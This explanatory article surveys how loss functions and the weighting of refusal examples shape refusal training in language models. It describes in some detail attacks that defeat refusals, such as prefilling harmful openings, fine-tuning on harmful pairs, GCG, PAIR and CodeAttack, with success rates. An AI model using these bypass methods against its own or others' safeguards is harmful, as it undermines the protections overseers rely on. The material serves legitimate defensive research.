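# How the training loss and the weight given to refusal examples affect whether a language model learns to refuse

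## How refusal is trained, weighted and measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers first train it on a very large body of text, which produces a model that will continue almost anything, including a request for help with a burglary. Refusal training then teaches the model to decline harmful requests, usually with some variant of "I'm sorry, I cannot help with this", and to keep answering the rest. How well this works depends in large part on the choice of loss function, which is the number that training reduces, and on how much weight refusals carry in that number relative to everything else the model is learning at the same time.

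Companies publish little about how they choose the training loss or the weight given to refusal examples. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), by researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere, reports that the makers of leading models don't release their safety training data even when they release the model. Most public evidence therefore comes from academics who fine-tune (train further) open models of roughly 1 to 13 billion parameters on public data.

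### The data

A typical training set has two parts. One consists of refusal examples, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal. The other pairs ordinary requests with helpful answers so that the model stays useful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines 20,000 instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests and answers, with 1,000 harmful requests for which GPT-4o wrote the refusals, so refusal examples make up just under 5% of the mix. They make up about half in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), which uses 5,000 harmful prompts, 4,500 prompts from Alpaca and 200 harmless prompts that look dangerous.

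WildJailbreak, the dataset from *WildTeaming at Scale*, divides its prompts more finely, into four types. It contains 50,050 direct harmful requests and 50,050 harmless requests that resemble them. It also contains 82,728 harmful requests written as jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals) and 78,706 harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks.

Some loss functions need a harmful answer to the same harmful request as well as a refusal, so that training can push the model away from the harmful answer. Such answers can be hard to obtain. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared several training methods and meant to hold the data fixed. For the methods that imitate a single response, they used 16,000 prompts from Alpaca and 4,000 from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. For the method that needs two responses, they had to use the original BeaverTails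 and ended up with 11,179 prompts, so the data changed along with the loss.

### One request through a training step

An example in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) begins with the request "Explain the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet". Suppose the target response is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with this." The training program splits both into tokens and feeds the request to the model, which returns a probability for every possible first token of a reply. Suppose the model gives 0.60 to "Sure", 0.05 to "I" and 0.35 to all other tokens combined (these numbers are invented). The loss at this position is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token in the data, "I", so it is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. If the model had given "I" a probability of 0.95, the loss would have been about 0.05.

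The program then repeats this for the second token, the third and so on. At each position the model sees the correct earlier tokens and not whatever it would have produced by itself. Once "I'm sorry, I" stands on the page, "cannot" is an easy guess even for a model with no safety training, so much of the loss on a short refusal probably sits in its opening. Adding up the positions gives the cross-entropy of the response:

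L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here x is the request, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the target response, and p is the model's probability. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowers the average of this quantity over the whole mixed dataset.

The gradient gives, for every parameter, the direction in which the loss would rise, and training moves each parameter a small step the opposite way. The gradient is easiest to calculate for the raw scores that the model computes just before it turns them into probabilities. It equals the predicted probability minus one for the target token, and the predicted probability for every other token. In the example, that makes −0.95 for "I", +0.60 for "Sure", and +0.35 spread over the rest. The update therefore raises the score for "I" and lowers the score for "Sure", though nothing in the data marks "Sure" as the start of a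 harmful answer. The score for "Sure" falls because the model gave probability to a token other than the target. Once the model gives "I" a probability of 0.95, the gradient for "I" is only −0.05. The example's weight multiplies this gradient, so increasing the weight then has little effect.

The same parameters serve every other request too, so the step has side effects. Lu and colleagues write the effect on another request x′ as a product:

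Δ log p(y | x′) ≈ −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

G is the gradient just described, and η is the size of the step. A turns a change in raw scores at x′ into a change in log-probabilities. K measures how similarly the model's raw scores for the two requests depend on its parameters. When K is large, a refusal learned on x spreads to x′. Refusal training depends on this spread because no dataset contains every harmful request, but the spread also leads models to refuse harmless requests, such as Lu and colleagues' example "How to kill a python process". They apply the formula only to the first token of the reply, partly because that token largely determines whether a refusal follows and partly because whole sequences complicate the analysis.

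### Preference pairs and the reference model

Cross-entropy needs one response per request. A preference loss usually works on a preference pair, written (x, y⁺, y⁻), in which y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. What such a loss tries to widen is the gap between them:

gap = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

The gap can widen because the chosen response becomes more likely or the rejected one becomes less likely. It can also widen when both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster.

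Many preference losses also use a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training began. If q stands for the probabilities of that copy, the loss looks at how far a response has moved since the start:

change = log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known loss of this family, measures how much the probability of each response has changed relative to a reference model, and compares the change for the chosen response with the change for the rejected one. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), for which Nguyen and colleagues needed their pairs, uses no reference model and adds a comparison of the two responses to the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the chosen response.

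The word "rejection" has two meanings in these papers. Lu and colleagues use "rejection rate" for the share of prompts that the model refuses, while Nguyen and colleagues use "rejected responses" for the losing responses in preference pairs. In safety data, the losing response is usually the harmful answer and the winning one is the refusal, so the two meanings are nearly opposite. "More weight on rejection" could therefore mean training the model more strongly to refuse or penalizing harmful answers more strongly. It is safer to use "refusal" for what the model does and "rejected response" for the losing response in a pair.

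### Where weight can enter

Refusals can gain or lose influence at four points in this process. The simplest is their share of the data. Repeating the 1,000 refusal examples of Lu and colleagues ten times gives 10,000 in a set of 30,000, a third of the total, but adds no new harms or ways of phrasing them.

Another is a multiplier on the loss of each example. Xue and colleagues write the objective as

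L = α × (summed loss on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (summed loss on ordinary requests)

with α between 0 and 1. Since these are sums and not averages, the sizes of the two sets still count. With 1,000 refusal examples and 20,000 ordinary ones, α would have to reach about 0.95 before the two parts carried equal weight. The same α can thus mean quite different things in two experiments.

Weights can also be applied to individual tokens. The cross-entropy formula above gives each response token a weight of one and each request token a weight of zero, but the response tokens could have different weights. A training program that averages the loss over all tokens in a batch can unintentionally underweight refusals, because a 12-token refusal then has a twentieth of the influence of a 240-token answer.

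Weighting also sets the balance between raising the probability of refusals and lowering that of harmful answers. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) trains a model against prompts that an automated attack keeps improving during training, and adds three losses together. A "toward" loss, −log p(refusal | x), raises the probability of a fixed refusal sentence. An "away" loss, −log(1 − p(harmful target | x)), lowers the probability of the harmful opening that the attack is trying to force. The third loss is ordinary SFT on general conversation, which keeps the model useful. All three have a coefficient of one, which is itself a choice of weights. The away loss is large when the harmful opening is likely (4.6 at a probability of 0.99) and close to zero when it is unlikely (0.01 at a probability of 0.01), so it has little further effect once training has made that opening unlikely.

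### What counts as an unseen request

Models need to refuse harmful requests that were not in their training data, so experimenters test them on such requests. These requests can differ from the training data slightly or greatly. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) helps experimenters distinguish these cases by providing 440 harmful requests, ten in each of 44 categories, and 20 rewritten versions of each request.

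The smallest change from the training examples is a new wording of a known harm, such as a question in place of a command, slang, misspellings, technical vocabulary or a persuasive preamble. Even this is easy to overlook, and the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used dataset, are all phrased as commands. A larger change is a new category of harm, as when a model trained to refuse help with fraud receives a request about self-harm. Datasets often cover categories unevenly. Across ten earlier datasets, Xie and colleagues found nearly three times as many fraud requests as self-harm requests. Requests can also come in a new language, from French to Tamil, or in a new adversarial format, such as a role play, a jailbreak template or a cipher.

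Difficulty does not rise steadily across these grades. When Xie and colleagues put their requests into ciphers and codes, most of the eight models they tested could not decode them and produced nonsense. Nonsense counts as a refusal, so compliance fell by some 15 to 68 points. GPT-4o complied more often under two of the four schemes, presumably because it could decode more. A low rate of harmful answers in a new format may therefore only mean that the model could not decode the request.

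Whether a request counts as unseen also depends on the tested model's training data. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes its 2,000 held-out adversarial requests as in-domain because they come from the same source as its models' training data. Nguyen and colleagues trained their models on BeaverTails, so they use 2,000 adversarial requests from the *WildTeaming at Scale* dataset as an out-of-distribution test.

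### Attack success and over-refusal

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that obtain a harmful answer:

ASR = (responses that the evaluator counts as harmful) ÷ (all test requests)

Lower is safer. The evaluator may be a list of phrases, a trained classifier or another language model, and it embodies some view of what success is. Mazeika and colleagues count a response if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, so computer code for a spying tool counts even if it would not run. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, want to know how much the answer would help an attacker. They score it as

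score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two grades run from 0 to 1. An eager but useless answer is a success on the first standard and earns close to nothing on the second.

A model can reach an ASR of zero by refusing everything, so ASR is paired with a measure of over-refusal, which *OR-Bench* (2024) defines as refusing although a safe and plausible answer exists. One of its examples is a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. *XSTest* (2023) attributes the problem to "lexical overfitting", or excessive sensitivity to particular words and phrases.

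| Benchmark | What it contains | Source |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510 harmful behaviours: 200 standard, 100 on copyright, 100 with a supporting text, 110 with an image | Mazeika and colleagues |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 harmful requests in 44 equal categories, plus 8,800 rewritten versions | Xie and colleagues |
| StrongREJECT | 313 harmful requests in six categories, with answers that a grader can check | Souly and colleagues |
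| WildJailbreak | about 262,000 training pairs; test sets of 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless adversarial prompts | *WildTeaming at Scale* |
| XSTest | 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones | *XSTest* |
| OR-Bench | harmless prompts that an automated pipeline generates to provoke refusals | *OR-Bench* |

Test sets are sometimes used as training data. The 200 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* come from XSTest. Lu and colleagues use 250 XSTest prompts in the first stage of their method and also list XSTest among their over-refusal benchmarks, so a good XSTest score is weak evidence of how the model handles prompts outside its training data.

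### Why two evaluators disagree

String matching, the evaluator that needs the least compute, searches a response for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" and counts the response as compliance if it finds none. It therefore misclassifies a response that apologises and then complies as a refusal, and one that avoids every listed phrase but offers nothing of use as compliance. Mazeika and colleagues also found that changing the number of tokens the model generates could shift a string-matched attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30%.

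The size of string matching's error depends on what the model tends to produce. Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 responses, mostly to jailbreaks, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. String matching overstated harm by 0.48 on average, while the HarmBench classifier was off by 0.01. Many jailbroken models had rambled without either refusing or helping. The gap was far smaller in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), which applied eight evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models under one attack. Its single human annotator found 48 harmful responses. String matching missed 7 of those and wrongly flagged 27 others, giving an ASR of 6.5% instead of 4.6%. Most of the responses were plain refusals, which string matching recognises.

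Model judges usually agree with human labels better than keyword matching does. Xie and colleagues measured agreement beyond chance (1 would be perfect) of 0.37 for keyword matching, 0.79 for GPT-4o and 0.81 for a 7-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned for the task. But model judges also disagree with each other. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier made Llama-2 look weaker than Llama-3 (4.4% against 1.9%), OpenAI's moderation tool made it look stronger (3.5% against 7.7%), and the human labels showed hardly any difference. The classifier had missed fake news and fake reviews, while the moderation tool, which sees only the response, had flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The result also depends on the cutoff. On the same 1-to-5 judgements, ASR was 4.6% with a cutoff of 3 and 1.3% when only a 5 counted.

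*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on attacks and models unlike those that produced the judges' training data. Many did little better than guessing, accuracy varied with the particular pairing of attack and model, and averaging several judges did not fix this. This is a problem for comparing training methods, because a new loss or a heavier weight on refusals can change how a model phrases its answers as well as how often it complies, and both changes may affect a judge's verdict. Papers also measure refusal differently. Nguyen and colleagues measure attack success rate (ASR) with a safety classifier and over-refusal with string matching, whereas Xue and colleagues use refusal keywords for both, so the ASRs in the two papers are not directly comparable.

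## Cross-entropy training on refusals and what it reinforces

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in a refusal, but it makes the largest updates for tokens that were initially improbable. In a refusal these are mostly the opening words, so the model mainly learns the opening.

### Why the opening gets the largest push

The softmax function turns the model's raw scores z into probabilities:

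pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If t is the target token, the cross-entropy at this position is

−log pₜ = −zₜ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The gradient comes from differentiating the loss with respect to one score, zᵢ. The first term gives −1 if i is the target and 0 otherwise. The second gives exp(zᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is pᵢ. Adding the two gives the gradient stated earlier, so the push on the target's score has size 1 − pₜ. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that cross-entropy therefore pushes hardest where the model is least confident and hardly at all where it is already confident.

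In the earlier example, the opening "I" got a push of 0.95. If "cannot" has a probability of 0.90 after "I'm sorry, I", its push is only 0.10.

Repetition also reinforces the opening of a refusal. Refusals of different requests may give different reasons, but they tend to begin alike. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to a set of harmful requests, and that a Gemma chat model of similar size began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. When refusals in a dataset share an opening, the gradients on its tokens all push the model in the same direction, while the gradients on later, more varied tokens probably cancel to some extent.

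In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured how probable each token of a reply is before any safety training. They used the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of reply, the probability of the next token rose steeply over the first few positions and then levelled off, so the base models can already continue either kind once it has begun. But the plateau was around 0.5, so training's push on a typical later token is still about half its maximum.

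Lyu and colleagues also prove a stronger claim under idealised conditions. If every token after some position has a probability above 1 − ε, then the squared size of the softmax derivative, which describes how much the probabilities move when the scores move, is below 2ε at those positions. These positions therefore add little to the gradient, and this stays true over repeated training steps. The squared size never exceeds 1/4 for any softmax, so the bound is informative only for very predictable text, where ε is below 1/8 and the probabilities are above 0.875. The theorem also caps the step size multiplied by the number of steps, so it covers only training with few or small steps. The measurements are better evidence than the proof, and they support the milder conclusion that each later token contributes less to training.

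Cross-entropy pushes hard on unlikely tokens because of the logarithm in the loss, and other losses can weaken that push. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) studies the family of losses (1 − p^α) ÷ α, in which the push on the target token is p^α × (1 − p). As α approaches 0, this becomes cross-entropy. With α = 1, the loss is 1 − p, and the push on a token with a probability of 0.05 falls from 0.95 to about 0.05. The α = 1 loss did much better than cross-entropy on mathematics, where the base models already gave the training tokens an average probability of around 0.8. Cross-entropy did better on a type of puzzle where that average was about 0.01, and the two were about equal on medical questions. A model that has never learned to refuse is likely to give the opening of a refusal a low probability, as with the puzzles, so cross-entropy is probably a sensible choice for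 teaching refusals, though these experiments did not involve any.

### Response length as a hidden weight

Training programs process examples in batches, and they have to combine the losses of all the tokens in a batch into one number. Take a batch with one refusal of 20 tokens and one helpful answer of 400. If the program averages over all tokens together, the loss is

L = (refusal's summed loss + answer's summed loss) ÷ 420

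and the refusal carries 20 ÷ 420 = 4.8% of the weight. If the program averages each response first and then takes the mean of the two, the loss is

L = ½ × (refusal's summed loss ÷ 20) + ½ × (answer's summed loss ÷ 400)

and the refusal carries 50%. Each refusal token now has a weight of 1/40 and each answer token a weight of 1/800.

The same arithmetic applies to a whole dataset. If the 1,000 refusals and 20,000 ordinary answers in the mix used by Lu and colleagues had these lengths, refusals would carry 4.8% of the weight under per-response averaging but only about 0.25% under pooled averaging. A dataset described as "5% safety data" could therefore give refusals either weight, depending on how the loss is averaged.

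Qi and colleagues give an example of a Llama-2-7B-Chat refusal that is 325 tokens long. Next to a 400-token answer, it would carry 45% of the pooled weight, more than nine times the share of the 20-token refusal, although both decline the request equally clearly. Most of the additional weight would fall on explanation and advice. With per-response averaging, the long refusal would still carry half the weight, but each token of its opening would count about a sixteenth as much as in the short one.

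Most published formulas give longer responses more weight. Wang and colleagues average the loss over all token positions pooled across responses. Li and colleagues sum the loss over the tokens of each response before averaging across responses, which also gives a 400-token answer twenty times the weight of a 20-token refusal. However, a training program may not weight the responses in a batch as the paper's formula does, and the difference is large enough to matter when comparing two experiments that both used "cross-entropy".

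### How deep the change goes

Qi and colleagues asked where in a response safety training changes a model. They took the 330 harmful requests of HEx-PHI, a benchmark that covers 11 kinds of harmful use, and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo answer them. At each position k they gave the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer to a chat model and to the base model behind it, and compared the two predictions for the next token using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

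KL = Σ p_chat(v) × log [p_chat(v) ÷ p_base(v)], summed over all tokens v

The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as they differ. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, it was much higher over the first few tokens than afterwards. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, with a divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and about 0.5 at late ones.

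KL divergence shows only that two models differ, and the difference may be unrelated to safety. Bach and colleagues found that the tokens the base model favoured more than the chat model did were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar decline outside safety contexts. The behavioural tests are therefore more convincing than the KL divergence results.

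In one test, Qi and colleagues forced base models to begin their responses with a refusal. Without an opening, the Llama-2 base model gave harmful output for 68.6% of the requests. The opening "I cannot" reduced this to 16.4%, and "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced it to 2.1%. For Gemma, the figures were 85.4%, 8.7% and 1.0%. A model that had learned only how to begin a refusal would therefore look almost as safe as a fully trained chat model.

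They also tried the reverse on Llama-2-7B-Chat, forcing it to begin with part of a harmful answer, a technique known as prefilling. ASR rose from zero with nothing prefilled to 42.1% with five harmful tokens and 57.0% with forty. Bach and colleagues report 47.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with only four. In the extreme case, Qi and colleagues explain, a model could give the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0 and every later token a probability of 1. The whole answer would then have a probability of 0, but anyone who supplied the first token would get the rest.

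Explanations of this shallowness differ. Qi and colleagues attribute it to the training data, because people who write refusals for supervised fine-tuning don't begin with part of a harmful answer, and a model that already refuses from the first token rarely starts that way during reinforcement learning. Lyu and colleagues stress the weak gradient on later refusal tokens. Bach and colleagues argue that gradients weaken along a response because later tokens depend on longer contexts and influence fewer of the predictions that follow.

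The training data seems to provide the most direct explanation for why prefilling attacks work. In these attacks, the model has to continue a response that already has a harmful beginning, such as "Step 1". Ordinary refusal examples contain no such beginnings, so cross-entropy never measures the model's error after them, and any change in its behavior there has to spread from other contexts. Weak gradients late in a refusal explain why training changes the refusal's later words little, but not what the model does after "Step 1".

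*ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on defending models in multi-turn conversations, still treats shallow safety training as normal for current models. It also describes a model that writes an assessment of the request before deciding whether to comply. In this model, the effect of training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades after it. If this holds more generally, training has the most effect around the point where the model decides whether to comply, which in an ordinary refusal is the first few tokens.

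Refusals that depend on a few tokens are also easy to remove, and cross-entropy training removes them as fast as it teaches them. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The chat model gave the opening tokens of these answers very low probabilities, so the loss and gradient were largest on those tokens. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

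Fine-tuning on harmless data had a similar but weaker effect. Ten steps on a dataset of database queries raised the attack success rate (ASR) to 13.6%, and ten on dialogue summaries raised it to 22.1%. After more than 600 steps, the rates were only slightly higher, at 14.9% and 25.5%. Qi and colleagues suspect that this happens because the chat model assigns high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the new examples begin with the answer. Training would then make large corrections to the model's openings, which would disrupt the openings of refusals too. They propose a loss that limits changes to the model's probabilities for the early tokens during later fine-tuning.

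### Refusals that follow a harmful beginning

If the trouble is that training never shows the model a refusal after a harmful beginning, an obvious remedy is to add such examples. Qi and colleagues pair each harmful request x with a harmful answer h and a refusal r, and minimise

−log p(r | x, first k tokens of h)

The harmful tokens are only context and carry no loss, so the model doesn't learn to produce them. For the filing-cabinet request, a training text might be "Here are the steps. First, find a I'm sorry, I cannot help with this." No human annotator would write a refusal that starts mid-sentence like this. The number of harmful tokens, k, is 0 in half the cases, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and a random number from 1 to 100 in the other half.

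They applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat with 256 such triples, training for ten epochs (passes through the safety data). Each batch had 16 refusal examples and 64 ordinary requests from Alpaca. The chat model itself had written the answers to the ordinary requests, which was meant to preserve its normal behaviour. ASR with forty prefilled tokens fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. Attacks that don't prefill anything also succeeded less often. ASR under GCG, an automated search for a string of tokens that makes the model comply, fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on HEx-PHI. When attackers sampled many replies under different settings and kept the worst, ASR fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. Against CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task, ASR was still 53.5%, down from 82.5%.

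How far into a response the protection reaches depends on how long the harmful beginnings in the training data are. Qi and colleagues varied the maximum length and measured ASR (in %) for different numbers of prefilled tokens, together with the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness:

| Longest harmful beginning in training | 5 prefilled | 20 prefilled | 40 prefilled | 160 prefilled | AlpacaEval |
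|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 42.1 | 56.1 | 57.0 | 47.9 | 51.8 |
| 5 tokens | 3.0 | 30.6 | 41.8 | 40.0 | 50.9 |
| 25 tokens | 0.9 | 6.4 | 15.2 | 22.7 | 50.7 |
| 50 tokens | 1.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 14.8 | 50.1 |
| 100 tokens | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 49.5 |

Training on the beginnings of harmful answers, up to five tokens long, helps a great deal when the answer is already five tokens long and much less when it is twenty. The effect extends beyond the trained depth but weakens there, though a limit of 25 tokens still more than halves the attack success rate (ASR) at 160. These results are also evidence against the idea that gradients are too weak late in a response, because ordinary cross-entropy taught the model to refuse a hundred tokens in, from only 256 triples, once the data included refusals partway through harmful answers. A refusal token is very improbable in the middle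 of a harmful answer, so its gradient there is close to the maximum.

This experiment's baseline was the untouched chat model, so the augmented model's advantage could have come from the additional refusal training, the harmful beginnings, or both. Lyu and colleagues trained the same chat model on the same safety data, once with plain refusals and once with 50 tokens of the harmful answer before each refusal. With 25 tokens prefilled, ASR was 75.3% after training on plain refusals and 3.8% after training on the prefixed ones. With 100 tokens prefilled, it was 84.3% and 20.9%. Protection against prefilling evidently comes from the harmful beginnings rather than from more plain refusals.

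The augmented training examples protect less well against someone who can retrain the model. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, attacks on Qi and colleagues' augmented model still succeeded 55.2% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the original model.

### Decoupled Refusal Training

A training example with a harmful beginning teaches one switch from harmful text to refusal, at one randomly chosen point. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, keep this component and add another that teaches the switch at every point. They call the combination Decoupled Refusal Training, or DeRTa. Its loss on a harmful request x with refusal r and harmful answer h is

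L = −log p(r | x, first k tokens of h) − Σⱼ log p("Sorry" | x, first j tokens of h)

In the first term, k is random and can be anything up to the full length of the harmful answer. The second term sums over every position in the harmful answer, starting with j = 0. At each position, the text so far is harmful and the target for the next token is "Sorry". A harmful answer of 200 tokens therefore provides 200 training examples of switching to a refusal, compared with one from the first term. As before, the harmful tokens themselves carry no loss.

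Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters and two Mistral models, the larger of which combines eight 7-billion-parameter networks. They mostly started from versions without instruction tuning. The training data had 60,000 ordinary requests and 3,000 harmful ones from BeaverTails. The baseline, standard refusal training, used 6,000 refusal examples because each DeRTa example contains two responses. They tested the models with up to 200 harmful questions per attack and judged the replies by hand.

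Averaged over six attacks, ASR on the base 70-billion-parameter Llama fell from 70.6% with standard refusal training to 8.8% with DeRTa, while average helpfulness barely changed (81.9 to 81.4). For the larger Mistral, Yuan and colleagues report a fall from 79.1% to 8.7%, but this excludes CodeAttack, on which DeRTa did comparatively badly. Over all six attacks, ASR fell from 77.1% to 12.6%. On the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama, DeRTa reduced ASR from 34.9% to 2.2% and helpfulness from 89.3 to 87.0. It also raised the base Llama's over-refusal rate on XSTest from 18.8% to 64.0%, until 200 prompts from that benchmark were added to the training data.

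An ablation on the 70-billion-parameter Llama separates the two components. The figures are ASR in %:

| Training | CodeAttack | PAIR | JailbreakChat | SelfCipher | CompletingAttack | AutoDAN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard refusals | 86.0 | 76.0 | 41.0 | 51.5 | 95.0 | 74.0 | 70.6 |
| Harmful beginning only | 88.0 | 78.0 | 35.5 | 21.5 | 25.0 | 36.0 | 47.3 |
| "Sorry" at every position only | 28.0 | 36.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 12.0 | 14.6 |
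| Both | 21.5 | 24.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 8.8 |

Harmful beginnings help most against CompletingAttack, which removes the chat formatting and rephrases the request as a statement for the model to continue, a situation close to the one they train for. They do nothing against CodeAttack or against PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request until it looks innocent. The "Sorry" targets account for most of the improvement against both attacks. A harmful request disguised as code may become recognisable only after the model has started to answer, and a model trained to stop at any point in a response can still stop then. After training on the "Sorry" targets, 22.3% of responses contained a refusal word beyond the thirtieth token.

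It is less clear that practice at every position causes the gain, because the "Sorry" targets also add a lot of weight to refusal examples. With a 200-token harmful answer, the second term raises a refusal example from 20 target tokens to 220. In a pooled batch with a 400-token helpful answer, the refusal example's share of the weight rises from 4.8% to 35%. The ablation doesn't hold the number of refusal targets constant, so it can't separate the effect of their position from the effect of their number.

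When Yuan and colleagues trained all the parameters of the smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama, they set a dropout rate of 95% on the "Sorry" targets, which would leave about 10 of the 200. DeRTa still reduced average ASR from 53.1% to 8.3% across five of the same attacks plus GCG. This suggests that the method doesn't need most of the additional weight, at least in a model of that size. A direct test would compare the "Sorry" targets with standard refusals given the same total weight.

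## Giving refusal examples more weight or a larger share of the data

Duplicating refusal examples, scaling up their loss, or dropping some of the ordinary examples raises the share of the training signal that comes from refusals. Unlike the "Sorry" targets of Decoupled Refusal Training, these methods don't change where in a response refusals appear.

### The effective share

In the weighted loss of Xue and colleagues, α multiplies the summed loss on harmful requests and 1 − α the summed loss on ordinary ones. Only the ratio of the two coefficients affects the balance, so it is easier to work with w = α ÷ (1 − α), the weight of a refusal example relative to an ordinary one. Setting α to 0.5 gives w = 1, which is plain mixing, and setting it to 0.8 gives w = 4. If refusal examples make up a fraction f of the dataset, then

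effective share = w × f ÷ (w × f + 1 − f)

With refusals at 5% of the data and a weight of 5, this is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.95), or 20.8%. It is less than 25% because the additional weight also increases the total. Other weights give the following shares for the same dataset:

| Weight on each refusal example | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 19 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent α | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
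| Effective share | 5.0% | 9.5% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 50.0% | 72.5% |

The formula counts examples and doesn't account for their length. If 5% of the examples are 20-token refusals, the rest are 400-token answers, and the loss is averaged over all their tokens together, a weight of 5 raises the refusals' share of the total weight to only about 1.3%.

The effective share also depends on whether the program sums or averages the loss over each part before combining the two. If it averages, the effective share is α, whatever the sizes of the parts. Xue and colleagues take their refusal data from Qi and colleagues, who used 256 harmful requests, and include about 22,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca in their main comparison. With these numbers and α = 0.2, the effective share is 0.3% if the program sums the losses and 20% if it averages them. Averaging seems likelier, because refusal examples also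 made up 20% of each batch in the training by Qi and colleagues.

### Repeating an example and multiplying its loss

If one refusal example contributes the gradient g, then k copies of it contribute k × g, and so does a single copy whose loss is multiplied by k. Copying and reweighting would therefore move the model in the same direction if the program computed the gradient over the entire dataset before each step. The size of the step could differ, because many programs divide by the number of examples, which copying increases, but changing the learning rate would correct for this.

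Real training uses small batches, where weighting refusals and repeating them have different effects. If batches of 16 are drawn at random from a dataset with 5% refusals, about 44% of them contain no refusals. Giving refusals a weight of 5 doesn't change that figure, but it multiplies each refusal's contribution to the gradient by five. Including each refusal five times instead raises refusals to 20.8% of the examples, and only 2.4% of batches then lack one. Once the overall scale is adjusted, refusals contribute the same amount to the gradient on average under both methods, but with weighting the variance of that contribution from batch to batch is five times as large. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each batch's gradient, would also shrink the gradients of some heavily weighted batches and so remove part of the intended extra weight.

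The optimiser can matter even more. Adam, which most developers of language models use in some version, keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its square, and moves the parameter in proportion to the first divided by the square root of the second. Consider a parameter that only refusals affect, with one example per step and a gradient that is always g when a refusal comes up:

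multiplied loss: (w × f × g) ÷ (w × √f × g) = √f

repeated examples: (s × g) ÷ (√s × g) = √s

where s is the effective share after repetition. With f at 5%, the average step is 0.22 times the learning rate for every value of w, since the weight cancels. Repeating the refusals five times raises it to 0.46. This is an extreme case. Most parameters serve refusals and ordinary answers alike, and for those a higher weight does tilt the step towards refusing. But if the data consist of nothing except refusals, multiplying their loss by 5 has practically no effect under Adam.

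When a refusal example is repeated, the program also computes a new gradient from the updated model each time, and this gradient is smaller if the refusal has become more likely. Multiplying the loss by five applies the whole increase in a single update, which may overshoot. However, with five copies and four passes through the data, the model sees the same request twenty times and may memorise it. None of the experiments described below compares repetition and multiplication at the same effective share, so it isn't clear how much these differences matter for refusals in practice.

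### A few hundred refusals

The idea that a small number of safety examples is enough goes back to *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* by Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023). They added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca examples, so safety examples made up 0.5% to 9.1% of the data. The safety examples were based on harmful questions from a public collection of attempts to provoke a chatbot. GPT-3.5-Turbo turned the questions into instructions and wrote the safe responses, most of which were refusals. The researchers trained LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Falcon on each mix, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small set of additional parameters.

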